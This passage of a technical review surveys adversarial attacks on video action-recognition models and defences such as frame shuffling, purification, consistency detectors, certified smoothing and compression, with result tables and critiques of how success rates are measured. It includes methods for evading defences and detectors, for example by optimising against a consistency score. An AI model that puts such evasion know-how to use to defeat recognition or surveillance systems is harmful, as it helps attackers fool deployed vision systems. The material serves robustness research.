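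However, these models are weak. The six models that Wei and colleagues attacked scored between 81% and 90% on unaltered UCF-101 clips, so even the best result here is far below what a developer would expect from a working system. Some of the other figures can't be right. On HMDB-51, the ResNet trained on multi-step attacks scored 15.7% on unaltered clips but 24.4% under an iterated attack with ε = 16. Accuracy under a proper attack can't exceed accuracy without one, because the attacker can always leave a clip unaltered.

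Training on stronger attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) found that training on optimal attacks failed, and proposed raising the perturbation budget gradually during training.

### Reordering the frames

Temporal shuffling needs no retraining. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues fill each position in the clip with a frame from a few places earlier or later. They move short runs of frames together to keep some of the natural motion. With a maximum shift of four places and runs of three frames, frames 14 to 16 might fill positions 10 to 12. They repeat the shuffling ten times with different random choices and combine the predictions, so each clip takes ten passes through the model instead of one.

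They compared this with two defences from image research. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, while denoised smoothing also tries to remove the noise before classification. The test used 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four models originally classified correctly. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered clips, then under BIM with ε = 4, then under an attack called expectation over transformation (EOT).

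| Model | No defence | Temporal shuffling | Randomised smoothing | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 100%; 0.3%; 5.5% | 97.7%; 94.1%; 97.6% | 77.9%; 44.4%; 55.1% | 88.3%; 60.1%; 31.1% |
| SlowFast | 100%; 2.3%; 7.9% | 95.9%; 89.1%; 94.8% | 77.8%; 45.7%; 58.6% | 92.2%; 51.5%; 36.4% |
| ir-CSN | 100%; 8.3%; 13.2% | 88.1%; 70.3%; 74.3% | 75.8%; 51.7%; 52.2% | 89.3%; 67.6%; 37.4% |
| X3D | 100%; 1.8%; 9.2% | 90.8%; 37.6%; 52.2% | 80.9%; 63.0%; 58.1% | 90.1%; 74.4%; 74.4% |

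Shuffling did very well on I3D and SlowFast but poorly on X3D, where a perturbation made for one frame also works in nearby positions. The settings for each model came from trials against the same BIM attack, so the BIM results are somewhat optimistic.

When shuffling protected them, all four models did better under EOT than under BIM, even though EOT is supposed to be the harder test. An attacker using EOT knows about the defence and averages the gradient over many random reorderings, much as temporal translation averages over shifts. That attacker could have run BIM instead, so this version of EOT must have been a weak attack. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible orders for EOT to cover.

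Shuffling a video's frames can't remove a pattern that is the same in every frame, so an attacker who uses one doesn't need to account for the possible frame orders. Hwang and colleagues computed such patterns for a different purpose, with ε = 4, and the patterns reduced accuracy without a defence to between 8% and 28%. They don't report testing the patterns against shuffling.

FeatureFool's still pattern kept most of its success after reordering. Tang and colleagues didn't report accuracy on unaltered clips after the defence, so some of the remaining successes may be mistakes caused by the shuffling.

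### Added patterns and purification

*Defending Video Recognition Model against Adversarial Perturbations via Defense Patterns*, by Lee and Ro (2023), describes a defence that adds perturbations to the frames of an incoming video to make the model harder to fool. These patterns are computed from an already trained model, which again avoids retraining. With this defence in place, FeatureFool still succeeded on 64% to 68% of clips, five to eight percentage points lower than without it.

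Purification tries to restore the original video before classification. The older method DiffPure adds noise to the whole clip and removes it with an image-generating network, while FlowPure maps the altered clip directly to a clean one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, argue that a direct mapping may leave much of the perturbation in place because the altered and clean clips are so similar. Their method therefore destroys part of the clip first:

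x₀ = m · x′ + (1 − m) · noise

Here x′ is the altered clip, and m is a random mask that is 1 for values to keep and 0 for values to replace. During training, the mask keeps between 20% and 60% of the values. A network learns the difference between x₀ and the clean clip, then moves from x₀ towards the clean clip in small steps, usually ten or twelve. A second loss term gives more weight to coarse content than to fine detail.

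The table shows results for C3D on UCF-101. The first column gives accuracy on unaltered clips after the defence. The others give the share of successfully attacked clips for which the defence restored the correct label. PGD has a budget of ε = 8, and CW searches for the smallest perturbation that works. DiffHammer is an adaptive attack, which means it takes the defence into account, in this case by approximating the gradient through it and averaging over its random choices.

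| Defence | Unaltered clips | PGD | CW | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shuffling | 92% | 74% | 79% | 6% |
| Defence patterns | 94% | 56% | 44% | 19% |
| DiffPure, faster version | 89% | 72% | 75% | 11% |
| FlowPure | 94% | 77% | 82% | 12% |
| FMVP, general version | 96% | 78% | 83% | 31% |

Tests with ordinary attacks ranked the defences incorrectly. Shuffling restored more clips than defence patterns did after PGD and CW, but far fewer after DiffHammer.

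Testing a defence only on attacks computed without it proves little. The attacker has computed a perturbation for the model f, but the clip actually goes through f(D(x)), where D is the defence. Almost any change to the input can disturb a finely tuned perturbation, so a high score may only show that the attack was computed for the undefended model. For example, if the defence adds a fixed pattern d, the defended model is f(x + d), and an attacker who knows d can compute gradients at x + d as easily as at x. Local Gradients Smoothing failed for the same reason once Chiang and colleagues included it in the gradient calculation.

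FMVP's 31% might also drop under an attack designed for it, since DiffHammer was built for diffusion-based purification. The paper's headline figures of 87.5% against PGD and 89.5% against CW, averaged over UCF-101 and HMDB-51, come from separate versions trained on those attacks. Against DiffHammer, these two versions averaged only 22% and 17.5%. The training set was a random 60% of the clips in the two datasets. UCF-101 contains groups of clips cut from the same source video, so the training set probably included clips from the same videos as many test clips.

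A defence that fails against an adaptive attack can still help against a transfer attack, because the attacker may not know it is there. But an attacker can add a published defence to the surrogate as a precaution, and FeatureFool's results show that some patterns get past defences even without this precaution.

Purification also takes time. On one high-end consumer graphics card, FMVP took 1.4 to 2.9 seconds per video, compared with 3.6 seconds for the faster version of DiffPure and 35.9 for the slower one. The usual input for C3D is 16 frames, which last about half a second at 30 frames a second, so FMVP would probably be too slow for live footage.

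### Checking whether neighbouring frames agree

Since a network usually computes similar features for neighbouring frames, a simple detector could measure how much those features differ:

s = average over t of 1 − cos(φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊₁))

If neighbouring frames normally have a cosine similarity of 0.95, s is normally 0.05. A clip with s = 0.4 would then be suspicious, although scene cuts and fast movement can also raise s.

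Detectors based on temporal consistency have existed since at least 2020. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes one called AdvIT, which flags altered frames but doesn't recover the correct label. Another detector also reconstructs altered frames from clean neighbouring frames, though its developers had tested it only against black-box attacks. This repair can't work if the attacker alters every frame, as most of the transfer attacks do. *PAT* (2021) trains a detector on artificial perturbations instead of real attacks.

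Some attacks are easier for the detector to catch. Kim and colleagues' universal pattern and the "local" term in Wang, Guo and Wang's attack both make the features of neighbouring frames less alike. TVA, the attack on video foundation models, directly maximises what such a detector would measure, because its temporal loss is the same formula as s, applied to the model's embeddings.

It would be easy to try to evade the detector by subtracting a penalty:

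maximise J(f(x + δ), y) − λ · s(x + δ)

A larger λ makes the clip look more consistent but leaves the attacker less freedom to fool the model. There seems to be no published test of a video transfer attack optimised against a consistency detector in this way, so it is unknown how much this would weaken the attack. TVA may weaken only slightly, because the temporal loss added very little to the damage. Kim and colleagues' attack would probably weaken more, because it gained much more from disagreement between frames.

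Attackers can also choose a method that keeps the perturbation consistent across frames from the start, such as FeatureFool or the attack on video quality metrics by Gotin and colleagues. These attacks would produce little signal for a detector that relies only on disagreement between frames.

FMVP can also detect altered clips from the size of the correction that its network predicts. Tang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.98 for PGD and 0.79 for CW, where AUC is the probability that a random altered clip scores higher than a random clean one. PGD's larger perturbations were thus much easier to detect. They didn't test an attacker who was trying to keep the score low.

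If attacks are rare, even a good detector would produce many false alarms for each attack it catches. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary videos. In a million uploads, it would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless videos.

### Random noise and guaranteed bounds

Certified defences try to avoid the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version of randomised smoothing in 2019. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and chooses the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the label can't change for any perturbation shorter than

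R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

This guarantee is very weak for the attacks considered here because a video has so many values. With σ = 64 brightness levels, which is heavy noise, and p = 99%, the guaranteed radius R is about 149. A perturbation that changes all 4,816,896 values of a 32-frame clip by 16 levels has a length of 16 × √4,816,896 ≈ 35,100. A perturbation of length R spread evenly over the clip would change each value by only 0.07 levels. The smoothed model may resist larger perturbations in practice, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' tests, but the proof doesn't cover them. In those tests, smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered clips to between 76% and 81%.

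*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) bounds changes to the optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between frames. Finding a change that flips the label gives an upper bound on how much change is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a barely visible change to the flow of a hammer-throwing video is already unsafe. Because these bounds apply to motion, they don't directly give a safe limit for changes to pixel values.

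### Removing comments

Bullet-screen comments need a different defence because they make large, visible changes to a small area. In the FeatureFool experiments, the comments fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 76% of clips. Temporal shuffling or defence patterns reduced this to 46% to 52%. Shuffling probably isn't enough because a comment moves only one pixel per frame.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the text removal that Chen and colleagues suggested. Covering the text with a grey box could backfire, because the attacker has chosen positions where covering the picture harms recognition. Yang and colleagues fooled an image network using only plain grey rectangles.

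Restoring the picture would be better, and the comments' design makes this possible. If a comment is partly transparent, a program that knows its colour p and its transparency setting α can reverse the blending:

x = (255 · x′ − p · α) / (255 − α)

In the earlier example, white text with α = 200 changed a pixel from 100 to 222. The formula gives (255 × 222 − 255 × 200) / 55 = 102, almost the original value. The formula doesn't work for solid text (α = 255), because nothing of the original pixel remains. But the letters scroll and have gaps between them, so the program could often copy a hidden pixel from a nearby frame where it is visible. Compression and camera movement would make both methods less accurate. The program would also have to leave genuine text alone, such as a sign or scoreboard that helps identify the action.

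The closest tested system defends object detectors, which locate objects in a picture instead of labelling actions. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents Themis, which finds and masks adversarial patches in key frames. To save computation, one version uses optical flow to estimate where the patch is in the frames between them.

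### Compression, resizing and frame rate

In most of the experiments, researchers add the perturbation to a clip that is already decoded and resized, then give it directly to the model. A real video site would process the altered video before passing it to a model. There seem to be no published figures for how well temporal translation, I2V or Kim and colleagues' pattern survives this processing, so the following is mostly inferred from how the processing works.

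JPEG compression represents each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step for one pattern is 40, an original strength of 82 rounds to 80. A perturbation that raises the strength to 92 is removed, because 92 also rounds to 80. If the perturbation raises it to 102, the result is 120, so compression doubles the change from 20 to 40. Steps are usually larger for fine detail, so compression tends to remove fine noise and keep coarser patterns.

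Video compression also saves space by storing many frames as differences from their neighbours. A perturbation that changes from frame to frame adds to these differences, so it is harder to store accurately. Compression may therefore weaken attacks that make neighbouring frames inconsistent, and the inconsistency also gives detectors a signal. Comments should survive compression much better because they change pixels far more.

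Several defences use compression deliberately. *Defense for Adversarial Videos by Self-Adaptive JPEG Compression* (2021) adapts the compression to the video and combines it with a defence based on optical texture. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (2024), by Song, Cong and colleagues, uses compressive sensing, which rebuilds a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. They acknowledge that their system slightly lowers accuracy, needs extra training and takes longer to process each video.

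Compression systems based on neural networks may add a weakness. *RoVISQ* (2023) attacks these systems to make videos use more bandwidth or look worse, and also attacks the classifiers that receive the compressed video.

Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Halving a picture's width and height averages four neighbouring changes of +16, −16, −16 and +16 to zero, but leaves four changes of +16 unchanged. Resizing should therefore weaken smooth patterns, such as Xie and colleagues' procedural noise, less than pixel-by-pixel noise.

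Changing the frame rate moves frames to new positions and may drop some of them. This could weaken an attack, since in the shuffling experiments, moving frames by no more than three places neutralised most BIM attacks on I3D. But a frame-rate change keeps the frames in order, so it is probably less disruptive than shuffling. Universal patterns that work from any starting point should be less affected.

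### Filming through a camera

An attacker who can't edit the video file has to put the pattern in the scene, for example on clothing or a screen. The camera then records it at an unknown angle and distance, in changing light and with some blur and noise, and usually compresses the video. A change of 16 brightness levels per pixel, aligned exactly with the model's input, is unlikely to survive this. A flicker that changes the colour of the whole frame has no fine detail to lose, and Pony, Naeh and Mannor designed such an attack in 2021 to work "over the air". Hwang and colleagues raised I3D's accuracy under this attack from 29% to 83% with temporal shuffling, but they appear to have tested it only on digital video.

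Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reported in August that researchers had tested 31 million patterns intended to disrupt surveillance AI. The results were promising, but there were significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. The project did not test the transfer attacks on action recognition described here, so we can't infer from it how much less effective those attacks would be. But its results suggest that success rates measured on digital files are a poor guide to how well an attack would work in front of a camera.

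## What the results show about how video models recognise

Perturbations computed on photographs fool video models on most clips. This suggests that the models recognise actions largely from how things look rather than how they move. It could also mean that image and video networks both rely on fine patterns that people don't notice. Both conclusions depend on how reliable the success rates are, which vary greatly with how researchers choose clips, count errors and select target models.

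### What a success rate counts

Wei and colleagues tested their image-to-video attack on one clip per class, using only clips that all six target models classified correctly. This prevents the models' existing mistakes from counting as successful attacks, but it also favours easy clips. If the models' errors were independent, all six would be right on only 21% of Kinetics-400 clips. The real share is higher because models tend to fail on the same clips. But the test leaves out clips that only some of the models get right. Those are probably the easiest to disrupt, so the models may be somewhat more vulnerable on ordinary clips than these experiments suggest.

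The samples are also small. With 400 clips, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and with the 101 clips from UCF-101, the margin is nearly ten. Comparisons between two attacks on the same clips are usually more precise.

Kim and colleagues probably left in the clips that the models already misclassified, which make up nearly 29% of their Kinetics-400 test. If r is the reported success rate and a is the accuracy without an attack, the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns is roughly

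(r − (1 − a)) / a

This correction also changes comparisons between attacks. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the reported rates were 79.3% for Kim and colleagues' pattern and 54.4% for a universal version of the momentum attack, which made the new pattern about one and a half times as successful as the older one. The corrected rates are about 71% and 36%, which make it about twice as successful.

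Wang and colleagues' benchmark of image attacks seems to have the same problem. BIM fooled an undefended transformer (ViT) on 7.5% of photographs but an adversarially trained network on 39.7%. The defended network probably misclassifies almost 40% of the photographs even without an attack, which is more likely than its being five times easier to fool. The formula for the success rate counts every wrong label as a success.

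Even accuracy without an attack is hard to reproduce. Wei and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 85.4% for six model designs on UCF-101. Kim and colleagues downloaded the models that Wei's group had released for those designs and measured an average of 90.4%, with each model scoring between three and six points higher. The two groups may have chosen frames or test clips differently.

### Two results for the same attack

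The temporal translation attack, which averages gradients over shifted copies of a clip, has an average success rate of 48.60% on UCF-101 in its original paper. Wei and colleagues report much lower rates for the same attack and dataset in the supplement to their image-to-video paper, with 13.61%, 18.81% and 16.33% depending on the surrogate.

The choice of targets cannot be the explanation, because the original averages must have left out the smaller version of each surrogate, as the supplement does. Wei and colleagues describe the original averages as covering all black-box models, which would include these smaller, easily fooled versions. But the supplement's three UCF-101 rates for the momentum attack, 22.03%, 30.45% and 48.27%, average 33.58%, exactly the figure in the original paper. The Kinetics-400 averages also match, at 40.60%, as do both averages for the attention-guided attack.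 The supplement's low rates on Kinetics-400 are therefore not evidence that the smaller versions inflated the original average.

The number of steps is a much better explanation for the drop. The original 48.60% appears to be for one step, and the supplement's rates look like those of a ten-step attack without momentum. The rate for the attack that uses spatial shifts fell just as sharply, from 45.96% in one step to an average of 10.7% in the supplement. Wei and colleagues don't state the number of steps for the supplement's results, but no other difference between the papers seems large enough to explain the drop.

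The two papers' figures can therefore go in one table. Each rate is an average over the three surrogates and includes only targets whose design differs from the surrogate's.

| Attack | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Temporal translation, one step | 48.6% | 61.6% |
| BIM, ten steps | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Temporal translation, ten steps | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Momentum, ten steps | 33.6% | 40.6% |
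| Momentum and temporal translation, ten steps | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| I2V with four image networks | 65.7% | 77.9% |

The image networks still beat temporal translation, but by much less than the supplement suggests. Their lead is 49 points on UCF-101 and 43 on Kinetics-400 against the ten-step version, but only 17 and 16 against the one-step version. Comparing a new attack with a badly chosen version of an old one can therefore more than double the new attack's apparent advantage.

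The matching averages also suggest that both papers used the same runs, although their descriptions differ. Wei and colleagues describe the UCF-101 clips as every other frame from a stretch of 64 in one paper and as 32 consecutive frames in the other. They also write in the image-to-video paper that they trained the Kinetics-400 models from scratch, but their code for temporal translation uses ready-made models from GluonCV, a public collection. Someone trying to repeat the experiments would have to guess which description is right.

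### What a fair comparison needs

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing an attack mainly with others of the same kind, reporting how much computation it takes, and testing it on convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. They also recommend current weights for the standard ResNets, because newer versions trained with more varied pictures are more robust, which means a network's name doesn't fully identify the target.

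Another recommendation is to save altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. Many experiments give the model fractional pixel values, which these files can't store. For example, if an attack changes a value from 100 to 101.6, a standard PNG file stores 102. Rounding matters little when the budget is 16, but a video attacker would usually have to save the clip in a compressed format, which could change the pixel values much more than rounding does.

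The video experiments fall well short of these recommendations. The six standard target models share a type of backbone, so results on them are far from independent. The attacks compared on them also use very different amounts of computation.

Untargeted success is also a lenient measure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BFA, an attack that alters intermediate features, succeeded 71.6% of the time on average when any wrong label counted, but 4.3% when the model had to output a label the attacker chose.

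### Shared weights and shared designs

An attack can transfer because two models recognise actions in the same way, or simply because one is a modified copy of the other. Kim and colleagues report results that can be used to estimate how much the second reason matters. They computed universal versions of BIM on three UCF-101 models and tested them on Kinetics-400 models. Wei and colleagues had made the UCF-101 models by fine-tuning Kinetics-400 models, so each surrogate was probably a fine-tuned copy of one of the targets.

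| Target | Reported success rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained on Kinetics-400 | 86.6% | 81% |
| Smaller version of the same design | 69.6% | 58% |
| Different design | 49.2% | 29% |

The corrected success rate is about half as high on models of different designs as on smaller versions of the surrogate, even though all the targets were trained on the same dataset and use similar backbones. Much of what transfers must therefore be specific to a design or a set of weights. A high success rate on a model similar to the surrogate is weak evidence about video recognition in general.

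Attacks computed on four quite different image networks all worked on video models, which shared weights can't easily explain. But the image network that worked best, ResNet-101, was also the most similar to the targets. Some video networks also start from an image network's weights, as I3D can, so the surrogate's weights might be distantly related to the target's. Testing image-based attacks on video models that didn't start from image weights would show how much inherited weights contribute to transfer.

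### Appearance and motion

Wei and colleagues attribute I2V's success to features that image and video networks share. They also found that perturbations computed on a non-local video network changed the average activity of the channels in the second-to-last layer of an image network, ResNet-101. They didn't compare this with the effect of random noise, so it isn't clear how much of the change is specific to adversarial perturbations.

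Video models may still use motion even though they share features with image models. A video network computes motion from the pixels of successive frames, so noise in the frames disturbs that calculation too. Even a model that relied entirely on motion might be vulnerable to I2V.

Experiments that remove the motion are better evidence, but freezing a clip or dropping frames also produces an input unlike anything the model saw in training, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to motion. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, De-An Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tried to correct for this by generating more natural replacement frames and choosing which frames to keep. They estimated that motion added 6 percentage points to C3D's accuracy on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics, where simpler tests had suggested 25 and 15.

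Later work on newer networks reached a similar conclusion. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) compared a network's internal responses to pairs of videos that shared either their static content or their movement. Most of the models favoured static information. Some datasets that researchers had considered tests of motion also favoured static information.

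A bias toward appearance can come from the training data. If most basketball clips show a court, a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise courts. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi, Gao and colleagues trained a network to be unsure of the action when they masked out the people, and to learn features from which the type of scene could not be predicted. The network then adapted better to other datasets and tasks than one trained without these constraints, which suggests that the ordinary network had relied on the scenery.

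None of this proves that static bias is why image-based attacks transfer. If it is, those attacks should work less well on a model like Choi and colleagues' or on one trained on Something-Something, where labels depend more on movement. The main tests of I2V and of Kim and colleagues' patterns used only UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, where appearance is usually enough to identify the action.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the models respond to changes over time. Their attack makes neighbouring frames less consistent with each other, which should weaken it against a model that simply averages its scores across frames. Suppose an attack on two frames leaves the correct class with a score of 1 in each and gives a wrong class a score of 1.5. If the wrong class is the same in both frames, it wins by 1.5 to 1. If it is different in each frame, and each wrong class scores 0 in the other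 frame, both average only 0.75 and the correct class wins.

In the experiments, differences between frames made the attack stronger, even with equal computation. The target models are therefore probably doing more than averaging frames. But their sensitivity to flicker does not show that they use motion to recognise actions. A filter that detects change may contribute little to the label of an ordinary clip and still respond strongly to a flicker that never occurred in training. A model can therefore rely mostly on appearance and still be easy to disrupt with changes between frames.

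### What one frame can do

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues (2021) altered only one frame of each clip and reported high success rates, which they attributed to the structure of the models. Kim and colleagues describe the method as choosing a vulnerable frame and running BIM on it. Hwang and colleagues also found universal perturbations for a single frame.

This is surprising if one thinks of a video model as averaging separate scores for each frame. Suppose a model averages the margins of 32 frames, where a frame's margin is the score of the correct label minus that of the highest-scoring wrong label. If every margin starts at 5, an attacker who changes only one frame has to push its margin below −155 to make the average negative.

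Real models don't always give frames such equal influence. If the slow pathway of a SlowFast network takes one frame in 16 from a 64-frame clip, it processes only four frames, so altering one changes a quarter of its input. Later layers can then spread the change to features that cover the whole clip.

The attack uses the target model's gradients, so it shows the worst that one adversarial frame can do. It doesn't show that the model normally recognises actions from a single frame. A model could combine evidence from every frame of an ordinary clip and still be misled by an extreme signal from one of them.

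### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a more general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't use. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, but a small perturbation can reverse them. If different networks learn the same patterns, a perturbation that reverses them will transfer between those networks.

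In the two-class version of their definition, the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f assigns a number to each picture x. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

average of min y · f(x + δ) > 0, where the minimum is over all δ within the budget

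A feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.1 levels brighter than a reference value in one class and 0.1 levels darker in the other, with independent random variation of 5 levels per pixel. A single pixel identifies the class barely better than chance. But the sum of the differences averages +1,000 or −1,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so its sign gives the correct class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.2 levels toward the other class reverses the averages, and the same rule is then wrong 97.7% of the time.

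To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph in a training set so that an existing network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then gave it that label. To a person, many of the photographs looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The perturbations must have contained information about what the classes normally look like.

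Targeted transfer attacks provide some further support, since they work only if the surrogate and target associate similar patterns with the same label. The most successful one in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, L2T, learns which transformations of the picture to use. When computed on ResNet-50, it made VGG-16 give the attacker's chosen label to 80.5% of photographs and Swin, a transformer, to 84.3%, which can't be chance with 1,000 possible labels. The rate for an adversarially trained network was only 0.2%, which is expected if that training stops a network from using fragile patterns. But another attack, OPS, reached 45.2% against the same network, so adversarial training doesn't make targeted transfer impossible.

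Several researchers have objected that the explanation covers only some adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the real classes. His result is compatible with the explanation for transfer, but it means a successful white-box attack isn't evidence of a predictive pattern.

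Goh (2019) pointed out that the altered photographs might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features of their new class, which could account for part of the 63.3%. Ilyas and colleagues had run a stricter version that always replaced each class with the same other class, so that any ordinary features still visible pointed to the wrong answer. The new network reached 43.7% even then, which means traces of robust features can't explain the whole effect.

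A later objection is more relevant to video foundation models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patterns were also useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns were much less useful to these networks than ordinary features were, which suggests that they depend partly on how a network learns. VideoMAE, the encoder that *From Pretrain to Pain* attacks, also learns without labels, by filling in hidden parts of videos.

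No one seems to have published the relabelling experiment for video. It would involve altering clips so that a video model assigns them to the wrong action, training a second model on those wrong labels, and testing it on ordinary clips. Doing the same with perturbations computed on photographs would show whether image and video networks share patterns that predict actions. I2V's success doesn't show this, because the attack only moves features away from their original values, not toward another class.

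### Worst cases and ordinary distortions

An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change, so its success says little about how often a model would fail by accident. Geometry explains how a model can be very fragile in one sense and fairly reliable in the other. Suppose that the boundary between two labels is flat near a given clip, and that random noise with standard deviation σ changes the label with probability μ. The distance from the clip to the boundary then follows the same formula as the guaranteed radius in randomised smoothing:

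d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 16 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the boundary is about 37. Random noise with this σ on a 32-frame clip has a typical length of 35,100, over 900 times d, but it rarely causes an error because almost none of it points toward the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction would need to change each value by only 0.017 levels on average.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that image networks' adversarial examples were about as close to the original images as the networks' error rates in random noise would predict. If the same is true of video, tiny adversarial perturbations don't require any special defect, because a model that makes occasional mistakes in noise will have them. Transfer needs a further explanation, because the attacker has to find a perturbation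 that fools the target model without access to it.

In *A Large-Scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 90 kinds of ordinary distortion, such as noise, blur and compression. Transformers were consistently more robust than convolutional networks. All six models coped well with distortions of time on every dataset except Something-Something. This again suggests that they need little information about motion to do well on the other datasets.

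Models rank differently in these results than under direct attack. In Plinskiy and colleagues' tests, direct attacks succeeded about as often against video transformers as against convolutional networks, so a model that copes well with blur or compression isn't necessarily hard to attack.

The high success rate of randomly placed comments doesn't measure ordinary failure either, since the search could try thousands of arrangements for each clip.

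### Are larger pretrained models sturdier?

Larger and pretrained video models seem to be more robust to ordinary distortion. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that robustness increased with a model's capacity and the amount of computation it used. Schiappa and colleagues found that pretraining also helped, and that it helped transformers more than convolutional networks. The benefit of pretraining is plausible, because a model trained on more varied videos has seen more poor lighting and camera shake.

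The evidence on adversarial attacks is less encouraging. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* did great damage to systems built on pretrained video models, but the attacker had the encoder, so the result is better evidence of the danger of reusing public weights than of the effect of model size. Success rates for video-language models don't show the effect of size either, because they count changed answers, while rates for classifiers count changed labels. A useful test would run one attack, with the same budget, on several sizes of the same model.

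Research on small photographs suggests that making models larger improves robustness only slowly, even with adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of various sizes on CIFAR-10 and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their projections levelled off at around 90%, and getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. In a small test, people's accuracy also levelled off near 90%. This was because some perturbations had changed the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model that gives those pictures a different label isn't making a mistake.

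### Comparisons with human viewers

The main transfer papers don't report testing whether viewers still judge the altered clips correctly. Wei and colleagues write that their altered videos don't affect human decisions, and support this with frames from four clips. They are probably right for most clips at ε = 16, where the action usually remains obvious. This is less certain for clips whose labels differ only in a small detail.

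People recognise actions much better than models do when appearance is uninformative. For *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022), Ilic, Pock and Wildes turned action videos into moving noise. Any single frame looks random, but the noise moves the way the original scene did. All 11 networks they tested were much less accurate on these videos than on the originals, while people recognised the actions about equally well in both.

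In *Mimetics* (2021), Weinzaepfel and Rogez ran a more natural version of the same test, using 713 clips they collected of people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes. Viewers can typically tell that someone is miming tennis without a racket or a court, but standard video networks did poorly. Together, the mime and noise videos give stronger evidence than any attack does that these networks use appearance where people can use movement.

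People don't always need motion to recognise an action, though. In *Only Time Can Tell* (2021), Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues showed viewers clips with the frames in random order, and the viewers could still identify many classes of action. For those actions, a model that ignores frame order is using a shortcut that also works for people.

Adversarial patterns also have some effect on people. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the picture that the attack had pushed toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels. The effect was far too small to make anyone mistake one object for another, but it suggests that human vision is at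 least slightly sensitive to the patterns networks use. The study used still pictures, and there seems to be no similar test of whether adversarial changes to a video influence how people judge an action.
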